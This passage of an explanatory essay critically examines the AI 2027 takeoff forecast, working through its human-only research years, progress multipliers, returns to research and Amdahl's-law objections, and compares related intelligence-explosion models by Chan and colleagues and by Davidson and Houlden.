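| SIAR to ASI | 33.75 | 2.25^1.5 = 3.375 | 80 |

The published median for the last step is 95 years, while the median inputs give 80. The two differ because the simulation draws two uncertain inputs, H and the number of jumps, and the median of a result needn't equal the result at the medians. The number of jumps has an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5 and is used as an exponent, so the published interval for the step is very wide, from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

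The half jump for general ability deserves more suspicion than its size suggests, because making it a whole jump would raise the total from 1.5 jumps to 2 and the answer from 80 years to 137. One commenter on Newman's post thought this step needed more argument, given how much seemed to depend on it. Lifland gave two reasons to expect research skill to transfer to other fields. He said that an AI that can carry out long and varied projects in one field has learned how to carry out projects in general, and that an AI that learns from very little data can quickly learn what it needs to know about a new field. He agreed that the forecast hadn't justified the step thoroughly, saying they "didn't get around to it."

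In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman gave a reason for doubt, which is that some knowledge turns up only when people use a product in the world. For example, the self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot beside apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which evidently no one on the development team had foreseen. If many fields are like this, becoming superhuman at all of them takes more than research skill and a good memory, and half a jump is too little.

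### How much depends on the starting stock

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the stock of 10 as a quick estimate, and they didn't vary it in the simulation. A larger stock shortens the time from SAR to SIAR. With H kept at 5, a stock of 3 gives 49 years and a stock of 20 gives 14. As the stock grows without limit, the time falls towards 10 years, or twice H, which is also the answer without diminishing returns, when twice the distance takes twice the time.

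So a larger stock shortens the forecast. The doubling rule makes a team's waiting time proportional to its starting stock, but that rule applies when the returns to research are known. In this method, the forecaster judges H first and infers the returns from it. If adding five years of work to a stock of 20 years is enough to lift AI from the median researcher to the best, research must be very productive, because the addition is small. Five years is a large addition to a stock of 3 years, which suggests that research is unproductive and the next step will be slow.

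The formula also adds two quantities with different units. The stock is in "2025-research-years", but H is the time that the company's team would need once the milestone has arrived, in 2027. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, the team in March 2027 would be about four times as large as in mid-2025, and if λ is 1, ten 2025-research-years would equal 2.5 years of its work. With S = 2.5 and H = 5, the stock triples on the way to an SAR and has to triple twice more to reach an SIAR, so the second step takes 60 human-only years instead of 19.

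Perhaps Kokotajlo and Lifland had a 2025-sized team in mind when they chose five years. In that case the units match and the 19-year figure needs no adjustment, but the larger team of 2027 would do that work in less time. Either way, the forecast doesn't give the team's size, which changes the answer about as much as doubling H does.

### Where returns of 4 come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland also calculated the returns to research, which they call r, implied by their judgements. They used a survey result that the best researchers make progress about five times as fast as median ones, a gain of 2.3 doublings. In the central case, that gain takes five years of work, which raises the stock from 10 to 15, or 0.58 of a doubling. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If H is 10, the stock doubles once, so r is 2.3.

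The survey is the only measurement of AI research used in this calculation. The forecast doesn't use r to get the human-only years, because r and the factor of five both cancel out of the formula, leaving only S, H and the number of steps. The value r = 4 is a by-product, useful mainly for checking the judgements against other people's estimates.

| S | H | Years from SAR to SIAR | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
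| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 19 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 394 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 49 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 7.2 |

The 80% interval for H thus covers values of r from 1.3 to 17. The published estimates that Tadepalli collects have central values between about 0.8, for computer chess, and 1.9, for language models. One source gives only a range, from 1 to 4. The highest value in this literature is therefore 4, so the optimistic end of the human-only forecast, where r is 17, requires research to be several times more productive than anyone has measured.

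The survey figure is also weakly supported. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research taste alone. In the central case, replacing 5 with 6.25 gives an r of 4.5, and replacing it with 3.25 gives 2.9. Elsewhere in the forecast they use 3.25 to estimate how much an SIAR would speed up research, so the forecast uses two different sizes for the same gap.

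They compare their 4 with Davidson's best guess of 2 in 2022 and his later estimate of 1.2. The disagreement with the later estimate is real, because both 1.2 and the survey's 4 refer to the speed of research. A fixed team in Davidson and Houlden's model also gets four doublings of software efficiency from doubling its stock, but each of those adds only λ × α, or 0.3, doublings to the speed of research, for a total of 1.2.

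It is also large. With an r of 1.2, a stock of 10 and a fivefold gap, people would need 28 years to get from the median researcher to an SAR, and another 520 to reach an SIAR. Part of this comes from the unit problem. If the stock is instead 2.5 years of the 2027 team's work, an r of 1.2 gives 7 years for the first step, close to the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland judged likely, and 130 years for the second. Combining their estimate of the first step with Davidson's returns could therefore make the second step about seven times as long as they forecast.

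Kokotajlo and Lifland say their r is higher because Davidson measures progress in the wrong direction. He mainly looks at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old performance. One could instead ask how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match new performance. That number might be far larger, or might not exist, because some methods never reach certain abilities however long they run. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is not enough.

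They are probably right about the direction. An AI that can do something new is worth more to researchers than one that does the old things cheaply, and measurements on fixed tasks miss this difference. But the argument gives no reason to choose 4 over 3 or 10, and they grant that progress is harder to quantify when it is measured by new abilities. So the case for 4 rests on the five-year estimate, which was itself a judgment and was supposed to be what was tested.

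### Does the skill scale continue above the human range?

From SAR onwards, the method measures AI in units of a gap between people, but the data for that gap stop at the best researcher. In a company of 1,000 researchers with lognormal skill, the best is typically about three standard deviations above the median, so an SIAR is about nine above it. Only about one person in 10^19 would be that skilled, so no survey of researchers could measure the value of work at that level.

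The fit is doubtful even within the company. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that hiring standards cut off the bottom of the distribution and that, judging by salaries, the gap between the worst and the median seems much smaller than the gap between the median and the best. They set this aside for lack of time. The problem has little effect on the SAR-to-SIAR step, which uses only the upper half of the distribution, but it affects the last step, which compares the company with the wider field.

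The choice to measure skill in ratios matters more. Suppose the best researcher is worth five median ones. If skill is measured by subtraction, the best researcher leads the median by four median researchers, and an AI with twice that lead over the best would be worth 13. If skill is measured in ratios, the AI would be 25 times as good as the best researcher, or worth 125 median ones. With r at 4, reaching 13 takes about 4 human-only years and reaching 125 takes 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasonably chose ratios because they fit the spread of human ability better, but "twice as far above the best" then describes a much more powerful AI than most readers would picture.

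The formula also requires r to stay constant throughout. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that r should fall over time, but they expect this to have little effect over short periods. Even if the calendar period in their forecast is short, the research stock more than doubles between SAR and SIAR. If r halved at the start of this step, the step would take 61 human-only years instead of 19.

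They do argue that there is plenty of room above the best humans. Returns to skill show no sign of levelling off at the top of the human range, and it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were at the limit. They speculate that among a thousand or a million Earths' worth of people, someone would have about ten times better research taste than anyone today, which they loosely liken to an SIAR. Human minds are also only a small part of all the minds that could exist. They are unsure how much further the limit lies, and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. These arguments make a ceiling just above human level unlikely in AI research, but they don't show that each further doubling of work brings the same improvement as the last.

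ASI requires room for improvement over humans in every field. Newman notes in *When Decades Become Days* that computers far surpass people at chess, but that some writers see little room for improvement in messier skills such as forecasting or persuasion. If even one cognitive task can't be done much better than humans do it, no AI can meet the definition of ASI as written, and no number of human-only years would be enough to reach it.

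Tadepalli objects to any model that adds all research up into a single stock, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. Human-only years rely on a similar assumption about time, that the present staff would always find what an SIAR would have found if they had enough centuries. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks and lets quantity replace quality only within a task. He finds this easier to accept but doesn't consider it a full solution.

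The million years at the top of the last interval come from combining a slow first step with a large number of jumps. With H at 25 and three jumps, for example, the last step alone takes about 790,000 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their 90th percentile is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that progress on a fixed supply of chips would slow down that much before reaching ASI. Since a million years is longer than the human species has existed, the figure makes more sense as a count of doublings. Starting from the stock of 34 in the central case, a million years of work is about 15 doublings.

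But even a count of doublings assumes that people could eventually reach the later stage without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The speed-up from AI would then be infinite, and they say they aren't sure how to handle this. The human-only time for such a discovery would also be infinite, and dividing it by an infinite speed-up gives no forecast.

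## How do progress multipliers turn human-only years into calendar time?

Kokotajlo and Lifland give median human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years for their three gaps, or 118 years in all, yet they expect the whole takeoff to take about one year. The difference comes from the progress multiplier, how many times faster software improves with AI help than without it. They put it at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

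### A faster clock for the research stock

The definition compares two versions of the same leading AI company, one whose staff use AI to improve algorithms and one whose staff are not allowed to. Neither company can add much computing power, and the largest training run can grow by only about 1%. If the company without AI takes five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one week, the multiplier is 5.

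In the growth law, human researchers raise A^β at a rate of β × θ × E^λ. With a multiplier of m, software at a given level improves m times as fast, so the research stock net of duplication also grows m times as fast. One calendar year at a multiplier of 5 therefore adds five human-only years to the stock. If the multiplier stays at 5, a company needs four calendar years to do 20 human-only years of work.

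Diminishing returns are part of the reason the human-only years rise from 4 to 95. They don't affect the multiplier, because both companies face the same unsolved problems at the moment of comparison. A shortage of chips for experiments lowers the multiplier, since faster researchers still have to share the same chips.

### Where the 5 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They guess that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster but do little to shorten the wait for results or help people decide what to try next. They estimate that most of its value comes from using the company's chips better.

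| What changes with an SC | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Bugs and doomed runs waste less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more things | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Identical copies share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

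An example helps explain the top row. Suppose a company's best team normally gets a fifth of the chips. Giving it all of them today might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If writing code took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and with all the chips it might go about five times faster.

Multiplying the five effects gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and stressed that it was "just a guess". They rounded down partly because the same method gives an implausible answer for the next milestone.

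### Three estimates for a superhuman researcher

That answer is a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They multiplied the SC's multiplier of 5 by factors for seven more effects, such as better research taste from having more minds on each question. They thought the result was too high and gave more weight to two estimates based on surveys.

One of these builds up the SAR step by step:

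- **Everyone works 30 times faster (7 times).** On the same chips, each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them to 0.6 of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for frontier companies, whose work needs more chips, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 0.22 is about 7.
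- **There are 30 times as many researchers (3 times).** This number comes from thinking about what the extra workers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping them early.
- **Everyone is as good as the best (2.5 times).** Their survey of eight friends had put the gain from all-median to all-top staff at 6.25 times. A real company already has some top researchers, so they took the square root.
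- **The copies lack diversity (about half).** They call this a wild guess.

The product is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The first step contains a small error. The formula they give for the extrapolation yields 0.26 instead of 0.22, which would raise the 7 to nearly 8. Lifland wanted to raise it to about 10 anyway, since AI systems don't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep it unchanged.

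The other estimate starts from a March 2024 survey that asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because about half of AI progress comes from extra computing power that the copies wouldn't provide. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality and got 24. Davidson and Houlden start their simulation from almost the same scenario as the survey's, and they warn that guesswork strongly influences their results.

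They were surprised that 26 and 24 were so close, and chose 25. The agreement is weak evidence, because both estimates use the 2.5 from the same eight people and only the step-by-step one includes the penalty for lack of diversity. With that penalty, the 24 would fall to about 12. Using the Slack poll's 0.6 without adjustment would have raised the 26 to about 52.

The five employees' answers also cast doubt on the number for the SC. When they estimated individual effects, such as better debugging or smaller experiments, the effects multiplied to 14, nearly three times their direct answer of 5. People may count the same gain more than once, or forget that one bottleneck can limit all the gains. The SC's 5.8 comes entirely from this kind of multiplication, so a correction of the same size would reduce it to about 2.

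*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a similar number for the SAR by a thought experiment. It compares three companies that each use 10 million chip-years of computing power in total:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Typical mix | Among the world's 100 best |

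AutomatedCorp is a company with fully automated research, whose AI researchers experience one calendar year as 50 years. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. If NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's work in a tenth of its year or less, then by symmetry AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The essay's best guess is 20 times as fast.

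The essay acknowledges that the symmetry may fail. A wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much, and an AI company may likewise already have about the right balance of people and chips. The essay replies that AI researchers have worked with amounts of computing power that differ by a factor of more than ten million, so today's balance is probably not special. This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks that more and better researchers would hardly matter, but it doesn't measure the multiplier, because the answer depends on the reader's intuition about SlowCorp.

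The SAR's multiplier of 25 is based on survey answers from 19 people. (This excludes a Twitter poll with 185 respondents, which asked about having ten times more computing power, because the calculation needed the effect of having less.) None of the 19 had worked with thousands of tireless experts. Their answers give some reason to expect a multiplier well above 2 and well below 1,000, but no basis for choosing between 10 and 50. Even today's multiplier has become difficult to measure because, as the host of AXRP put it, "no one wants to give up their AI use".

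### Extrapolating to 250 and 2,000

For the later milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey's figure for research taste alone, a 3.25-fold gain from the median researcher to the best. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, so its multiplier is about 10 (3.25²) times the SAR's, or 250. They put ASI about 1.25 SAR-to-SIAR jumps above an SIAR, which would multiply the 250 by 18. Because they expected returns to fall, they reduced the 18 to 8, which gave 2,000.

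These numbers assume that a company can put ever more and better researchers to use. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to doubt this. Research is limited by whichever is scarcer, labor or the ability to divide it up, coordinate it and combine the results. Labor was usually scarcer in the past, but automation could reverse that. In the SAR estimate, a 30-fold increase in staff already brings only a threefold gain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had no data for that step either.

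### From multipliers to dates

Lifland's quick calculation on AXRP divides three human-only years by a multiplier of 5 to get three fifths of a year. This overstates the time, because the multiplier rises as AI improves. In the simulation, it rises exponentially from m1 at one milestone to m2 at the next.

Let x be the fraction of the human-only years already completed, so the multiplier is m1 × (m2/m1)^x. If the whole gap takes H human-only years, a small fraction dx of it takes H × dx divided by the current multiplier. Adding these up from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the calendar time:

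T = (H/m1) × (1 − m1/m2) / ln(m2/m1)

The first factor is the time the gap would take if the multiplier stayed constant, and the rest is the reduction due to its rise. For SC to SAR, dividing 4 human-only years by a starting multiplier of 5 gives 0.8 calendar years, and the rise in the multiplier roughly halves that time.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Years if it never rose | Years by the formula | Published median |
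|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The top row differs because the 4-year figure leaves out the 15% chance of zero years. Including that chance gives a median of 3.4 human-only years, which becomes 0.34 calendar years. The formula also gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years for this gap, close to the forecast's published 0.95.

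The published medians fit a multiplier that rises with progress through each gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the simulation interpolates the multiplier "over time", which could instead mean that it rises exponentially with calendar time, but then the later gaps would take only 0.19 and 0.11 years.

The published 90th percentile for SAR to SIAR is 56 years, but the formula gives 5.9. The intended figure was probably 5.6, since 56 years is also inconsistent with the forecast's 90% chance of an SIAR by 2034.

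The published medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is April 2028, 13 months after the SC. The median of the total exceeds the sum of the medians because each gap has a small chance of taking very long, and a long delay in any one of them makes the total long.

The starting multiplier affects calendar time more than the final one does, because the company spends most of the time at the lower multipliers. Between SC and SAR, the first half of the work takes about 70% of the time. If the SC's multiplier were 2 instead of 5, this gap would take 0.73 years instead of 0.40.

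The SAR's multiplier affects all three gaps. With a multiplier of 25, the three times sum to 0.86 years. The interval from the step-by-step estimate runs from 8 to 139, and if the later multipliers are scaled in proportion, the sum is 2.1 years at 8 and 0.3 years at 139. The published ranges reflect only uncertainty about the human-only years. Jurkovic and Lifland say in the notes to their simulation code (*AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*) that they had no time to include uncertainty about the multipliers.

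FutureSearch's median estimates for going from SAR to SIAR are 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year, which imply an average progress multiplier of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's average multiplier for their version of that gap is 64.

### The error in the timelines model

The AI 2027 team used a multiplier wrongly in its model for the years before the SC. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) measured part of the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 rate. They assumed that an AI that doubled the pace of software research would make software grow twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted.

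This ignores diminishing returns. A research team that gets twice as much done reaches the harder problems sooner, and its doubled effort then produces less progress. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and research effort doubles every year, so software quadruples every year without AI help. In year 0 the company gets an AI that doubles its research pace, and the multiplier stays at 2 forever.

| Year | Software without AI | Software with a lasting 2x | The mistaken calculation | Growth rate relative to no AI |
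|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 16 | 49 | 256 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 64 | 225 | 4,096 | 1.07 |

The growth rate doubles at first, then falls back towards normal. Software ends up four times better than it would have been. The general factor is 2^(1/β), which equals 2^r when λ is 1. Software here quadruples every year without the multiplier, so a permanent 2x multiplier puts it one year ahead. After three years, the mistaken calculation overstates software efficiency 18-fold. For growth to stay at twice its normal rate, the multiplier would have to double every year.

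On AXRP, Lifland illustrated the mistake with an AI that multiplies the pace of research by a million but exists when algorithms are almost as good as they can be. Such an AI would transform research today, but it would make very little progress in its own time. He said this error was one of the main reasons his team's later model predicts a later date for the automation of coding.

The takeoff calculation avoids the error, because its human-only years are meant to allow for the harder problems that remain at each milestone.

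The timelines code also had a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is AI's contribution. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, that gives 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06, so it greatly overstated how much early AI systems speed up progress. Fixing this made the median date for the SC about nine months later. The choice hardly matters above the SC, where interpolating only the part above 1 would change the time from SC to SAR from 0.40 to 0.41 years.

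### What counts as "without AI"?

The human-only years are calculated for a fixed number of researchers. The multiplier, however, is measured against a company without AI that keeps hiring on its past trend and whose computing power follows a projected trend. Dividing the years by the multiplier therefore mixes two baselines. If staff would have grown 2.3-fold a year, an estimate Tadepalli cites for OpenAI, and λ is 1, then after a year a multiplier of 25 over the growing company equals a multiplier of about 58 over the fixed one, so the simple division makes takeoff look too slow. The gap between the two multipliers is modest if takeoff lasts a few months, but after five years it would be more than 60-fold.

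Kokotajlo and Lifland use a projected workforce as the baseline instead of the company's actual staff. Otherwise, dismissing obsolete researchers would sharply raise a company's multiplier without any change in its AI. They call the projected workforce the least bad solution they found.

The definition is also unclear about whether the without-AI company can use older AI tools. In one place the company has no AI help at all, and in another it lacks only AI systems from after 2024. This makes little difference, since Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

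Discoveries that people could never make have an infinite multiplier, which is harder to combine with finite ones. In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading this as an average over fields where it is 1,000, higher or infinite. But multipliers don't average that way if a project needs all the fields. If half of the work goes 1,000 times faster and the other half becomes instant, the whole project goes 2,000 times faster. To reach a million, 99.9% of the work would have to become instant.

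### The Amdahl's law objection

The best-known objection to large multipliers uses the same arithmetic. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the formula for Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work goes N times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times faster. However large N becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If researchers spend 10% of their time on work that AI can't speed up, the limit is 10.

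Tadepalli derives a more general limit, which depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. With L units of human labour and a share α of tasks automated, research capacity can't exceed L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited computing power for the AI systems. Here σ measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. At σ = 0 they can't do so at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If λ is 1, so that pace is proportional to capacity, these are the largest shares of tasks that humans could keep at each multiplier:

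| Multiplier | Human share at σ = 0 | Human share at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (SC) | 20% | 45% |
| 25 (SAR) | 4% | 20% |
| 250 (SIAR) | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 2,000 (ASI) | 0.05% | 2.2% |

At σ = 0, a multiplier of 2,000 leaves room for one hour of human work in a 2,000-hour working year. For this reason, Newman wrote in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups of this size require almost every detail of the process to accelerate. AI research includes running experiments, cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and he expected some of these to be hard to automate.

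Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of this objection in the forecast. They pointed out that the time researchers spend on each task today doesn't limit the speed of the whole process, because AI can change which tasks are worth doing. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it. If AI picks experiments that are five times as valuable, progress goes five times faster with no time saved, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to 2.

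Newman replied that this works only if progress is the product of the quality of experiments and the speed of carrying them out, whereas real research has many parts that better choices can't replace. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at coding. Both points are reasonable. The example shows that Amdahl's law doesn't apply mechanically to a list of today's tasks, but not that better choices can overcome every bottleneck.

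Newman withdrew the objection after learning that an SAR, by definition, has no weak spots. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a related discussion, applies the same reading to every milestone, so each milestone's name refers to the AI's weakest essential skill.

The objection partly applies to the SC's multiplier of 5, because people still choose the experiments at that stage. If coding went 100 times faster and nothing else changed, coding would have to be 81% of the work for research to go five times faster. The estimate therefore depends on the guessed savings in computing power. Because the company spends most of the first gap near the starting multiplier, an error in this estimate has a large effect on the forecast.

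For the later milestones, the strength of the bottlenecks matters most. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) lists it as one of three things that determine AI's effect on research, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. The share of tasks left to people can also shrink, and at σ = 0, each halving of that share doubles the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

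One reply to Newman used the example of mathematics, which needs almost no equipment. The commenter expected a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than people, to speed up progress by a factor of more than 1,000. Newman's arguments seem to apply equally to mathematics. If they are unconvincing there, the obstacle in AI research must be something mathematicians don't need, and the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments.

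## When would automated research keep speeding itself up?

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a separate progress multiplier for each milestone, while other modellers derive the speed of automated research from the growth law. If AI systems do all the research, better software increases research effort, which in turn improves the software. But improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if effort grows fast enough to outweigh this, which happens when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

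### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI systems have replaced every human researcher. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Jones's law becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c combines the constants. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

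growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This is because A is twice as high at every point of the later doubling as at the matching point of the earlier one, which makes its proportional growth rate 2^(λ−β) times as high. Because β equals λ/r, the ratio of doubling times is also 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), or 2^(1/r − 1) when λ is 1. In that case, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before if r is 2, 89% if r is 1.2, and 119% if r is 0.8.

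The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI researchers make progress than a fixed human team working on the same software. It grows in proportion to A^λ, so it doubles once for every 1/λ doublings of software. Each doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This doubling-time ratio, b, depends only on r, whereas the corresponding ratio for software also depends on λ.

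When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, they take T/(1 − q) months in total. The current doubling time falls linearly to zero over this period. Halfway through, progress is twice as fast as at the start, and 90% of the way through it is ten times as fast.

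### Tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Alan Chan and colleagues work through an example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Averaging estimates for three fields of AI research gives them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to halve the computing power needed for training. The calculation has three steps:

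- λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before.
- The growth rate has risen tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
- Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Less than two months later, at 19 months, the same equation predicts infinitely good software, so it must stop being accurate near the end of the example, if not before.

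The value of r decides whether progress accelerates, but λ − β decides how fast. A λ of 1.40 is higher than most modellers assume. Keeping r at 1.39 and lowering λ gives much slower acceleration:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is 10 times faster | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 | 3,900-fold |
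| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 | 15-million-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 94% | 72 | About a trillion-fold |

Historical data allow better estimates of r than of λ, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that progress would accelerate and still not know whether a tenfold acceleration would take one year or six. In the slower cases, software must also improve far more to reach that acceleration, so it is more likely to hit its limits before then.

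The example is cautious in starting at today's pace, because full automation would probably bring a large jump in effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could already support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the 10^13 tokens (word fragments) that its chips can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a task that would take a researcher a working day. This assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. If such a workforce made progress five times faster at the start, every time in the table would be a fifth as long, so 17 months would become about three and a half.

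The assumption that effort is proportional to A is more doubtful. Existing estimates of λ and β for AI use training efficiency, which needn't translate one for one into more researchers. If training gets cheaper because models get smaller, running costs fall by less. Effort then rises only with the square root of A, so progress accelerates only if λ/2 exceeds β. In the example, λ/2 is 0.70 and β is 1.01, so progress would slow down.

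A developer could instead keep the training budget the same and get a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in proportion to A. They call this assumption "potentially questionable" and note that it could understate the gain, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Whether r is above the threshold depends partly on how many additional researchers one smarter researcher is worth, which nobody has measured.

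The example also keeps λ constant while research effort grows 370-fold. This means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI calls that implausible in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, though its analysis still finds a technological explosion probable. In the example, acceleration would stop as soon as λ fell below 1.01.

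### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated the law many times with different inputs. Each run starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's cognitive labour by 900. Computing power, including the part used for experiments, stays fixed from then on.

They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. They assume software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. The simulation divides three months by an initial speed-up to get the length of the first doubling. It then multiplies the length of each doubling by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next, where p is λ × α, the exponent that sets how strongly cognitive labour affects the pace of progress. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed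 amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of more parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Their separate estimates of the initial speed-up were mostly higher than 8. The estimates from surveys ranged from 10 to 28 and relied partly on the same answers that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. The growth law gave 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

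Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, it would take six years' worth of software progress to produce three years' worth of overall progress.

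They also think it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up. This probability follows from their assumptions about r, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. They gave equal weight to each proportional step between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. The simulation therefore adds no evidence about whether r is above 1.

It does show how little self-acceleration there may be just above it. With every input at its median, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the one before. Because r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, and by then the pace has risen by only about a third. The first year brings about 4.4 years of AI progress. If the pace had simply stayed at eight times the old one for software, the year would have brought 4. (These figures count eight software doublings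 per year of overall progress. A footnote in the paper gives four, but then a limit 16 years away would leave room for only eight years of progress, and 18% of the runs had ten or more.)

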